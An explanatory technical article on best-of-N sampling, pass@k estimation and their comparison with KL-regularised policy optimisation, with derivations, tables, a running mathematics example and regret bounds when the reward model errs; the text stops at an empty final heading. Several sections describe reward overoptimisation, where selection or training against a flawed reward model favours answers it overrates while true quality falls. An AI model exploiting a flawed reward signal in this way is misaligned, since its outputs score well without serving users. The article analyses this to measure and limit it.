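# Best-of-N and pass@k sampling as alternatives to training for language model alignment: regret guarantees and comparison with policy optimisation

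## What best-of-N and pass@k mean, and what they replace

Best-of-N sampling is a way to improve a language model's answers without changing the model. The model answers the same prompt N times, a second program scores the answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Pass@k is a related measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of k submitted answers is correct. Researchers call such methods inference-time alignment because they bring a model's output closer to what people want while the model is being used. The usual alternative is further training, which aims to make a single answer from the model score well.

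Both routes generally rely on the same kind of scorer, a learned program that estimates the quality of an answer and is sometimes wrong. The main questions in comparing them are how much each route improves answers and how badly the scorer's mistakes can damage them.

### Sampling from a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the computer draws one at random according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over complete answers. The base model is the fixed language model that supplies the candidate answers, and p(y) is the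 probability that it gives answer y. The base model has often already gone through several rounds of training.

A language model usually gives different answers when run twice on the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Low temperatures concentrate sampling on the most likely tokens, and high temperatures spread it more widely. This matters for repeated sampling because repeating a wrong answer doesn't help. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had one attempt at a programming problem, and at 0.8 when it had 100.

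### Reward models and policy optimisation

The true reward r(y) is the real quality of an answer, for example whether a proof is correct or how helpful a reply is. The selection procedure has no access to r(y), so it uses an estimate, r̂(y), from a learned reward model.

Most reward models learn from comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed hired labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked for the better one. They then took a language model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to predict the labellers' choices with the following rule:

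Probability that a person prefers y to y′ = σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of one point in score corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the answer, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding five to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot determine the zero point. Stiennon and colleagues chose to shift the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

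A scorer built this way is limited by its data. The team collected about 65,000 comparisons, and their labellers agreed with one another only 72% of the time. The larger of the two main reward models also tended to give longer summaries higher scores. When a person had improved a summary and made it shorter, other people preferred the new version in 76.4% of cases, while the reward model scored it higher in 62.6%.

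Policy optimisation uses the reward model to change the language model's weights, so that its answers score higher. "Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions, and here the action is the answer. Pure maximisation of the score would push the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

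maximise (average of r̂(y) over answers from π) − β · KL(π‖p)

Here π is the model in training, β sets the weight of the penalty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from π. It measures, in nats, how far π's answer distribution has moved from that of the base model p, and it is zero when the two are the same. If the base model gives a particular answer one time in 50 and π always gives it, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats.

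*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used this combination. Labellers picked the best of four answers, a reward model was trained on their picks, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then tuned the language model against it. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it deters the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on. The objective has an exact solution, the tilted policy, which gives each answer a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β). Training algorithms, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), only approximate it.

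The penalty limits but does not eliminate the damage from a flawed reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty step by step, labellers at first liked the summaries better. Their approval then fell while the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This fall in true reward from selecting or training too hard on a flawed reward model is called overoptimisation.

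### The best-of-N procedure

Best-of-N puts the same reward model to work after training instead of during it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as three steps for a given prompt:

1. Draw N answers independently from the base model.
2. Compute the reward model's score for each of them.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged, but each use requires generating and scoring N responses, though these can run in parallel. N is the only setting to tune. At N = 1 the procedure is the same as sampling from the base model, and a larger N optimises more strongly for the reward model's score, much as a smaller β does in training.

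Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant does not change the selected answer. The same rescaling would affect policy optimisation, where doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

Best-of-N entered the literature as a by-product of data collection. Stiennon and colleagues describe it as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning" in an appendix on how they gathered their data. They list versions with N from 8 to 512 and used the resulting summaries in the comparisons for later reward models.

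A year later, best-of-N produced the main result of *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). They trained a model to answer questions using a web browser, first by imitating people. They then used a reward model either to pick the best of several answers or to train the model further with reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time, and preferred the reinforcement learning model's answer to that same baseline 58% of the time. Best-of-64 used more compute per question, and Nakano and colleagues suspected that browsing favoured repeated attempts, because a model with 64 tries can visit many more websites and then judge what it found.

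In the same year, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to school mathematics with a scorer that needed no human comparisons. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" to predict the label. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions, and the top one was used as the answer. The labels were easy to produce but noisy, since some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Overoptimisation appeared here too. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall, which Cobbe et al. attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

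The term "rejection sampling" has two meanings. Nakano and colleagues use it as another name for best-of-N. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses it for a training method in which the developer selects sampled answers and fine-tunes the model on them. Unlike best-of-N, this method changes the model's weights.

### Pass@k and its estimate

Pass@k comes from the evaluation of computer programs, where tests can show whether an answer is right. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) translated informal descriptions of programs into code and counted how often a search found a working program within a fixed budget. The success rate was 44.7% with a budget of 100 compilations, compared with 25.6% for the single most likely translation. Chen and colleagues, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, credit this group with the metric and give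 it the form now in general use.

If each sample is right with probability s, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Nobody knows s, so it takes an estimate. The crude method draws k samples for each problem and records whether any passed, but one yes or no per problem makes for a noisy result. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of samples (200 in their case, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and compute

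1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Take 10 samples with 2 correct, and k = 3. There are 120 ways to pick three samples out of ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures. The estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score on a benchmark is the average of such estimates over its problems.

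The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repetitions of the experiment. Any k of the n independent samples are statistically equivalent to k new ones, so averaging over every possible group of k does not change the expected value. Chen and colleagues show that replacing s with the observed success rate c/n in the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is consistently too low. In the example, this estimate is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. It is equivalent to drawing from the pool with replacement, so the same failure can count twice. Some bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

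The formula needs at least k samples per problem, which *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies as the obstacle to measuring large k on large benchmarks. The estimate becomes noisy again when k is close to n, and *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that model rankings then become unstable. The samples must also be independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a misuse in which n is the number of test cases run on one program. The result is not a pass@k, because the test cases are not separate attempts.

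### A right answer in the pool and a right answer returned

Pass@k and the success rate of best-of-N are easy to confuse because both start with a batch of samples, but they differ in how a sample is chosen. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k samples.

Results from a version of Codex give an idea of how much the oracle contributes. The model solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Selecting the program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model, without running the tests, gave a success rate of 44.5%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between these last two rates the generation–verification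 gap. Here it is 33 percentage points, which is the share of problems where the model generated a correct program but the selection rule chose an incorrect one.

An intermediate case is to sample N answers and submit k of them. The selection rule has to narrow the pool but can keep more than one answer. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Best-of-Majority*. It suits a programmer who is willing to try three suggestions but not to read two hundred.

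| Quantity | Answers sampled | Answers submitted | Counts as success if |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@N | N | all N | any of the N is right |
| best-of-N | N | the one with the highest score | that one is right |
| pass@k with selection | N | k, chosen by some rule | any of the k is right |

On a given pool of answers, best-of-N can never do better than pass@N. Submitting the k highest-scoring answers falls between the two, and is the same as best-of-N at k = 1 and pass@N at k = N. All three give the same result when the scorer is perfect. Formal proof checkers and complete sets of software tests come close to this. Chat replies have no such checker, so a high pass@N for chat shows that the base model can produce good replies, but not that the user will receive one.

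### Regret, coverage and reward error

Guarantees about selection need a standard of comparison. The comparator is an ideal answer distribution against which to judge a procedure, and q(y) is the probability that it gives answer y. Huang and colleagues define regret as the comparator's expected true reward minus the procedure's:

regret = (average of r(y) over answers from q) − (average of r(y) over answers the procedure returns)

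Zero regret means that the procedure does as well as the comparator. When a procedure may submit k answers, Di and colleagues use the reward of the best one. The comparator need not be the best conceivable answer. If the base model would not produce that answer in a billion attempts, a guarantee against a weaker comparator can be more informative.

Whether a procedure can match the comparator depends on how often the base model produces the kind of answer that the comparator gives. The coverage coefficient measures this as the ratio of the two probabilities, averaged over the comparator's answers:

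C = average of q(y)/p(y) over answers from q

If the comparator always gives one answer, C is 1 divided by that answer's probability under the base model, which is also the average number of samples needed to get it. In general, C is the average, over the comparator's answers, of the ratio of the comparator's probability to the base model's. Uniform coverage, written C∞, is the largest such ratio, and it can be much larger than C. Suppose the comparator gives one answer 99% of the time, which the base model gives 33% of the time, and another answer 1% of the time, which the base model gives once in 100,000. The ratios are 3 and 1,000, so coverage is about 13 and uniform coverage is 1,000. A guarantee in terms of C∞ is correspondingly weaker, because a single answer that the comparator rarely gives can make C∞ large.

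The word "coverage" has another meaning in experimental work. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) uses it for the share of benchmark problems that at least one of N samples solves, which is pass@N over the benchmark. High coverage in this sense is good, unlike a high coverage coefficient, which means the base model seldom gives the desired answers.

The remaining ingredient is the quality of the reward model. The squared reward error is the average squared gap between the reward model and the true reward on answers drawn from the base model:

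ε² = average of (r̂(y) − r(y))² over answers from p

The squared error is averaged over the answers the base model typically produces, so a large mistake about a very rare answer barely affects it. Huang and colleagues use this measure because it is common in the theory of learning from preferences, and they acknowledge that it may not be the tightest. Sriraman and Block object more strongly, because rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N selects. They also doubt that a true numerical reward exists where people have only compared answers in pairs. This doubt is reasonable for essays and conversation, but much weaker for mathematics and code, where it is natural to score a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0.

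### A running example

Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem with one right answer, and that texts reaching the same result count as the same answer. The base model and the reward model behave as follows.

| Answer | Probability under the base model | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 0.02 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A flawed answer that the reward model overrates | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
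| The commonest wrong answer | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| All other wrong answers together | 0.6799 | 0 | 0 |

The comparator always gives the right answer, so its expected true reward is 1. The regret of any procedure that returns one answer is therefore the probability that the answer is wrong. For a single sample from the base model, this probability is 0.98.

Coverage is 1/0.02 = 50. Uniform coverage is also 50 because there is only one right answer, as Di and colleagues note for problems of this kind.

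The reward model underrates the right answer by 0.1, which contributes 0.02 × 0.1² = 0.0002 to the squared reward error. It overrates the flawed answer by 1, which contributes 0.0001 × 1² = 0.0001. The total error is only 0.0003, so the reward model looks accurate by this measure. But it ranks the flawed answer above the right one whenever both are in the pool, and the chance of having both in the pool increases with N.

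The chance that the pool contains the right answer is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 64% at N = 50 (the coverage coefficient) and 98% at N = 200.

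## Exact calculations when the reward score is right

If the reward model makes no mistakes, every score r̂(y) equals the true reward r(y), and overoptimisation cannot happen. We can then compare the methods by how much reward each gains for a given KL divergence from the base model. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, a small divergence is desirable because it implies that the base model's other abilities largely survive. Policy optimisation has an exact optimum for this trade-off, and elementary probability gives the exact distribution of best-of-N's answers, so we can compare the two without experiments.

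### Three formulas for best-of-N

Assume that no two draws ever receive the same score. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's answers that score lower. An answer of rank 0.9 beats 90% of fresh draws. A single draw from the base model is equally likely to have any rank. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N draws do, which happens with probability u^N. Differentiating gives

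density of the winner's rank = N · u^(N−1)

The base model's density is 1 at every rank, so N · u^(N−1) is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer of rank u.

This factor is largest at the top rank, where it equals N, so best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. Sriraman and Block prove the same limit with an argument that also covers tied scores. Picking one of the N candidates at random is the same as drawing once from the base model, and the random pick is the winner with probability 1/N. The base model's probability for any answer is therefore at least 1/N of best-of-N's probability for it.

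The win rate of best-of-N against a single fresh draw follows from symmetry. Suppose we draw N + 1 answers, give N of them to best-of-N and keep the other as the fresh draw. Each answer is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-N wins with probability N/(N + 1).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(N · u^(N−1)) over the winner's rank. The average of ln u over that rank is −1/N, which gives

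KL divergence = ln N − (N−1)/N

| N | Largest increase in an answer's probability | Win rate against a fresh draw | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 16 times | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 64 times | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 256 | 256 times | 99.6% | 4.55 |

At N = 16, the divergence is 1.84 nats rather than ln 16 = 2.77, because only the very highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely. For larger N, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats and halves the chance of losing.

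### Ties and the KL formula

For several years researchers, including Stiennon et al. and Nakano et al., treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami et al. showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns the bad answer with probability 1/2^N, so for large N it almost always returns the good one. Its divergence from the base model cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of all fresh draws from the base model are also good and a tie counts as half a win.

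The running example behaves the same way once its scorer is corrected to give 1 to the right answer and 0 to everything else. With N = 16, the pool contains the right answer 28% of the time. The true divergence is 0.51 nats rather than 1.84, and the win rate is 63% rather than 94%.

This is because an answer with probability 0.02 occupies a stretch of ranks 0.02 wide. Best-of-N favours the upper end of that stretch, and the formula includes this shift even though every rank in the stretch stands for the same answer and the output does not change. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a general proof by deriving the formula for the largest of N continuous random numbers and then mapping those numbers to actual scores and answers. The mapping may merge several numbers into one outcome, which can never increase a KL divergence.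 When scores are continuous and identify the answer, nothing merges and the formula is exact.

The size of the formula's error depends on the task. If every answer has a different score and none has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For long replies whose exact wording has a probability below one in a billion, that is at most 0.002 nats at N = 1,000. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", they found the formula loose at N of about 20. The formula also fails for long answers that a checker marks only right or wrong, because most scores then tie. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore overstated the divergence of best-of-N and made it look worse than it is.

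### The optimum of policy optimisation

The best possible trade between reward and KL divergence is the tilted policy. To derive it, let Z be the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the base model's answers, and define

π\*(y) = p(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any policy π,

(average of r(y) over answers from π) − β · KL(π‖p) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

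The term β ln Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* is the unique optimum.

The equation also measures how far any other method falls short of the optimum. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, use it to show that a method with nearly the optimal reward at the same KL divergence from the reference model must have nearly the same distribution as the tilted policy. If the method's average reward is ε below the optimum, its KL divergence from the tilted policy is ε/β.

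How close best-of-N comes to this optimum depends on how the base model's scores are distributed. The table compares best-of-N's gain in average reward over the base model with that of the tilted policy that has the same KL divergence.

| Distribution of scores under the base model | N | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N's gain as a share of the optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two possible scores | any | depends on N | 100% |
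| Evenly spread over an interval | 16 | 1.84 | 99.97% |
| Normal distribution | 16 | 1.84 | 92% |
| Three answers, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820 | 4 | 0.42 | 66% |

With two possible scores, both methods raise the total probability of the better answers and leave the relative probabilities of answers with the same score unchanged, so they produce the same family of distributions. In the running example with the corrected scorer, best-of-16 is exactly the tilted policy with β = 0.34. But the matching β varies between prompts, whereas a training run normally uses one β for all of them. For a prompt that the base model answers correctly half the time, the matching β would be 0.09.

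Evenly spread scores are equivalent to using an answer's rank as its reward, so the average reward is the win rate. The tilted policy beats a fresh draw 94.13% of the time, and best-of-16 does so 94.12% of the time.

For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average score by more than σ · √(2 · KL divergence). Mroueh proves this bound for any score whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, the bound is 1.92 standard deviations. The tilted policy reaches it, while the best of 16 draws averages 1.77.

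*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses the three-answer case to show that best-of-N can be far from optimal. Best-of-4 raises the share of the middling answer from 20% to 50%, because that answer often wins when the best one is missing from the pool. The tilted policy uses the size of each reward, not only its rank, so it leaves the middling answer near 19% and raises the best one from 5% to 34%. Its average reward is 0.32, compared with 0.24 for best-of-4.

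No fixed β is therefore equivalent to best-of-N. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match in which β shrinks roughly as σ/√(2 ln N). Halving β would then require raising N to the fourth power, for example from 16 to 65,536.

### The cost of sampling from the tilted policy

The tilted policy is hard to sample from directly because computing Z exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. Classical rejection sampling, which differs from both uses of the term described earlier, avoids this sum. A program draws an answer from the base model and accepts it with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the answer, it draws another. Accepted answers follow the tilted policy exactly.

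The average number of draws is 1 divided by the average acceptance probability. If nearly all of the base model's answers score at the bottom of the range, this comes to about

e^(reward range / β)

With rewards between 0 and 1, that is e^10, or about 22,000 draws per answer, when β = 0.1, and e^20, or about 485 million, when β = 0.05. These are worst cases. In the running example with the corrected scorer, the program accepts every right answer, so it needs about 50 draws on average no matter how small β is.

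A simpler procedure draws answers until one reaches a fixed score. Beirami and colleagues call it rewind-and-repeat and find that, at the same win rate, it uses fewer samples than best-of-N but has a higher KL divergence. If a draw reaches the threshold with probability w, the procedure takes 1/w draws on average, wins with probability 1 − w/2 and has a divergence of ln(1/w). To match the 94.1% win rate of best-of-16, it needs 8.5 draws on average, but its divergence is 2.14 nats instead of 1.84. The developer must also choose a sensible threshold for each prompt in advance.

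### Long answers

Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy, divided by the number of tokens m in an answer, goes to zero as m grows. They assume that the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They set N = e^(mδ), which allows both methods a KL divergence of up to δ nats per token.

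Under these assumptions, only the frequency of each token affects the reward. Among exponentially many samples, some will have unusual token frequencies, and best-of-N picks the sample whose frequencies give the highest reward. As answers get longer, these frequencies approach those the tilted policy produces. The two methods then have the same average reward per token, and by the earlier equation, closeness in reward implies closeness in distribution.

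The result concerns only the divergence per token, so the total divergence may still grow with length, though more slowly than the length itself. The number of samples required also becomes impossibly large as answers get longer. At δ = 0.1, an answer of 100 tokens requires about 22,000 samples, and one of 500 tokens about 5 × 10^21.

Small numerical tests in the same paper are more encouraging for practical values of N. For randomly generated base models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Random rewards are an easy test, though, because real tasks may have a few excellent answers among many poor ones.

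Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, later removed the assumption of independent tokens. They model the output as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. A state can contain the last few tokens, so this covers models with a short, fixed memory. With N = e^(mδ), the divergence per token again goes to zero. The proof requires the following assumptions:

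- The chain can get from any state to any other and does not run in a fixed cycle.
- Its first state comes from the chain's long-run distribution.
- The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring states.

Penalties for repetition fit this description, but the correctness of a proof does not, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. Real answers also have openings and endings, unlike a chain that starts in its long-run state.

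Balasundaram and Rameshwar also determine when best-of-N exactly equals the tilted policy at a finite N, provided that all scores are distinct. The scores must have a maximum b, and the share of answers scoring below l must equal e^((l−b)/s) for some constant s. The two policies are then equal at β = s/(N−1). A finite set of answers can only approximate this condition, but the divergence can be as small as about 0.00002 nats with 100 equally likely answers and N = 10.

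### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N changes the last step of best-of-N to bring it closer to the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* defines the method as drawing and scoring N answers, then returning answer i with probability proportional to e^(r(y_i)/β).

This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. As β approaches zero, the highest-scoring candidate gets all the probability and the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. As β grows without limit, all candidates become equally likely, which is the same as drawing one answer from the base model. For any fixed positive β, the output distribution approaches the tilted policy as N grows.

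The speed depends on the coverage coefficient C, with the tilted policy as the comparator. The bound is

KL(tilted policy ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ ln(1 + (C − 1)/N)

Ideally the method would divide each weight e^(r(y)/β) by Z, the average weight over all the base model's answers. It can only compute the average over its N candidates, which is unreliable when a few rare answers have very large weights. C measures how uneven the weights are.

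Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) show in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that C rises as β falls but never exceeds 1 divided by the total probability of the highest-scoring answers under the base model. In the running example with the corrected scorer, C is therefore at most 50, and 1,000 samples bring the bound below 0.05 nats. If that probability is unknown, the number of samples needed in the worst case is again exponential. For rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most ε takes about e^(1/β)/(4ε) samples, or 55,000 for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

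*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims that the 1/N rate cannot be improved, but the supporting example contains an error. Its formula for two equally likely answers gives a divergence of 1 nat at N = 1 and very small β, where the true value is ln 2. The upper bound is valid but often loose. For the three-answer case with β = 0.5 and N = 10, Liu, Wan and Gündüz (2026) calculate in *ExpBoN* that the bound is 0.045 nats and the actual divergence is 0.006 nats.

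Liu and colleagues propose a variant that converges faster. It adds random noise from an exponential distribution with mean 1 to each r(y)/β and returns the candidate with the highest total. An answer's total reaches r_max/β with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), which is exactly its acceptance probability in rejection sampling. If at least one of the N candidates reaches this threshold, the result is an exact draw from the tilted policy. The probability that none does shrinks geometrically with N. In the three-answer case, the divergence at N = 10 is 0.0004 nats. The variant still needs many candidates in the worst case, because N must be large compared with the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs.

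Soft selection also limits how far the output can move from the base model. For scores between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues bound the divergence between the two by ln(N/(1 + (N−1)e^(−R/β))). This bound never exceeds R/β, however many answers the method samples. With R = 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 2 nats.

### The same formulas with a wrong score

None of these calculations depends on the score being right. If we replace r with any other function without ties, such as the length of the answer, best-of-16 still wins 94% of comparisons judged by that function, with a KL divergence of 1.84 nats. The tilted policy is likewise optimal only for the score in its formula. A near-optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence, whether calculated or measured, is therefore no evidence about true reward if the reward comes from the same flawed score.

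In the running example, the original scorer gives 1 to a flawed answer and 0.9 to the right one. As N grows, best-of-N converges on always returning the flawed answer. Its win rate, measured by that scorer, approaches 100%, its KL divergence approaches ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and its true reward falls to zero. The tilted policy also converges on the flawed answer as β approaches zero, so a method that reaches the tilted policy with fewer samples may only reach the flawed answer sooner. Liu and colleagues give this warning about their own variant.

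Mroueh extends his upper bound on reward gains to imperfect scores. If every score is within ε of the true reward, best-of-N's gain in true reward is at most the earlier bound plus 2ε. This does not guarantee that true reward increases.

The KL divergence is also a weak safeguard against rare errors, because it grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability increases. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence is stricter because it grows with the factor itself. The limit of N on the density ratio is more useful here, since it holds for any score. In the running example, best-of-16 can return the flawed answer at most 16 × 0.0001 = 0.16% of the time.

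## Regret bounds when the reward model errs

When the reward model makes mistakes, drawing more answers makes the pool more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain a bad answer with a very high score. Huang and colleagues quantify both effects and give a selection rule whose guarantee, unlike that of best-of-N, does not worsen as the pool grows. Their theorems allow any bounded range of rewards, but the formulas are simplest when rewards and scores lie between 0 and 1, as in the running example.

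### A limit on every selection procedure

Huang and colleagues use their sample-and-evaluate framework, which treats the base model and the reward model as black boxes. For each prompt, a procedure draws answers from the base model, receives each answer's reward score and its probability under the base model, and returns one answer. The framework measures compute by the number of draws, N. Best-of-N, soft best-of-N and rejection sampling are all such procedures. The framework takes the reward model as given, however it was trained, and its guarantees apply to each prompt separately.

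Even unlimited sampling cannot overcome a flawed reward model. For any base model, any procedure and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a problem with squared reward error of at most ε² and a comparator with coverage of at most C such that

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the base model has C equally likely answers and the reward model gives them all the same score, but one is actually better than the rest by √(C · ε²). This answer has probability 1/C, so it contributes (1/C) · C · ε² = ε² to the squared error, which is all the error allowed. Because the scores are equal, the procedure cannot recognise the better answer even when it has sampled it, so drawing more samples doesn't help. Unless it picks that answer by luck, its regret is the full gap of √(C · ε²).

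Coverage matters because the rarer the comparator's answers are under the base model, the more the reward model can misjudge them without much effect on ε². With the running example's values, C = 50 and ε² = 0.0003, the gap in the simple case is 0.12 and the general lower bound is 0.03. These figures describe the worst problem with those two values. The running example is milder, so a good procedure can have lower regret on it.

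### Two sources of regret in best-of-N

Once N is larger than about C · ln(1/ε), Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

C · ln(1/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the term with N in the denominator shrinks, because a larger sample is less likely to miss good answers. But the square-root term, which accounts for the regret from relying on inaccurate reward scores, grows without limit.

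The cost of trusting bad scores follows from the fact that best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. Let b(y) be the probability that best-of-N returns answer y. The average size of the scoring error on returned answers is the sum of b(y) · |r̂(y) − r(y)| over all answers. We can split each term into two factors, b(y)/√p(y) and √p(y) · |r̂(y) − r(y)|. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

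average error ≤ √(sum of b(y)²/p(y)) · √(sum of p(y) · (r̂(y) − r(y))²)

The second square root is ε by definition. The sum inside the first is at most N, because b(y)/p(y) is at most N and b(y) sums to 1. The average error on returned answers is therefore at most √N · ε.

To bound the regret from missing answers, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a rule that imitates the comparator by rejection sampling from the same pool. The rule accepts a candidate y with probability q(y)/(M · p(y)), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring candidate in the pool, so its choice scores at least as high as the rule's.

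The imitation needs about M draws to accept one, so N must exceed M by a logarithmic factor. It also undersamples answers that the comparator is more than M times as likely to give as the base model is. These make up at most C/M of the comparator's output, because the ratio q(y)/p(y) averages C over that output. Choosing M = N/ln(4/ε²) gives the term C · ln(1/ε)/N, up to a constant.

The worst-case regret of best-of-N does grow with √N. For any N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a bad answer that the base model produces with probability 1/(2N). The reward model gives this answer the top score of 1, but its true reward is lower by √(N · ε²), as long as that is no more than 1. At least 39% of pools contain the bad answer, and best-of-N returns it whenever they do. The regret is therefore at least 0.39 · √(N · ε²), even if the best answer makes up half of the base model's output.

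### Why the best choice of N can still fall short

Leaving out logarithms, the two costs are equal when N = (C/ε)^(2/3). The bound on regret is then of order

(C · ε²)^(1/3)

For fixed coverage, the best-of-N regret bound shrinks like ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the lower bound for all procedures shrinks like ε. If a better reward model made ε 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound would fall by a factor of 1,000 but the best-of-N bound by a factor of only 100.

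Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for best-of-N, so a sharper proof could not close this gap. They number the possible answers 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each answer is a quarter as likely as the one before under the base model and, up to a cut-off, half as likely as the one before under the comparator. With the cut-off at 20, the coverage coefficient is below 8, while uniform coverage is over a million.

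A rule that picks from N samples cannot make any answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model. Every such rule therefore misses a share of order 1/N of the comparator's output. If the good answers are in that share, the regret is of order 1/N, which is more than ε^(2/3) when N is below ε^(−2/3). For larger N, a different assignment of rewards and scores gives best-of-N a regret of about √(N · ε²), which is also more than ε^(2/3).

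The hard problem may differ for each N, so the result applies to a developer who sets N using only the coverage and the squared error. A particular prompt may still have a better N, but finding it requires knowing the true rewards.

Best-of-N does much better when uniform coverage is small. If the comparator never makes an answer more than C∞ times as likely as the base model does, the imitation rule can use M = C∞ and reproduce every answer at the right rate. It fails only if it accepts none of the N candidates, which has a probability of at most e^(−N/C∞). The cost of missing answers now falls exponentially instead of like 1/N, so N can stay small. With N of about C∞ · ln(1/ε), the regret is at most of order

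√(C∞ · ε² · ln(1/ε))

This dependence on ε is optimal apart from the logarithm. The guarantee applies to tasks where each answer is either right or wrong. For these tasks, a natural comparator is the base model restricted to its right answers, for which C and C∞ both equal 1 divided by the base model's success rate. For graded rewards, C∞ can be exponentially larger than C, which may make the guarantee useless.

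The results above all measure regret in expected reward. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N is optimal up to constant factors when regret is measured in win rate instead.

### Best-of-N in the running example

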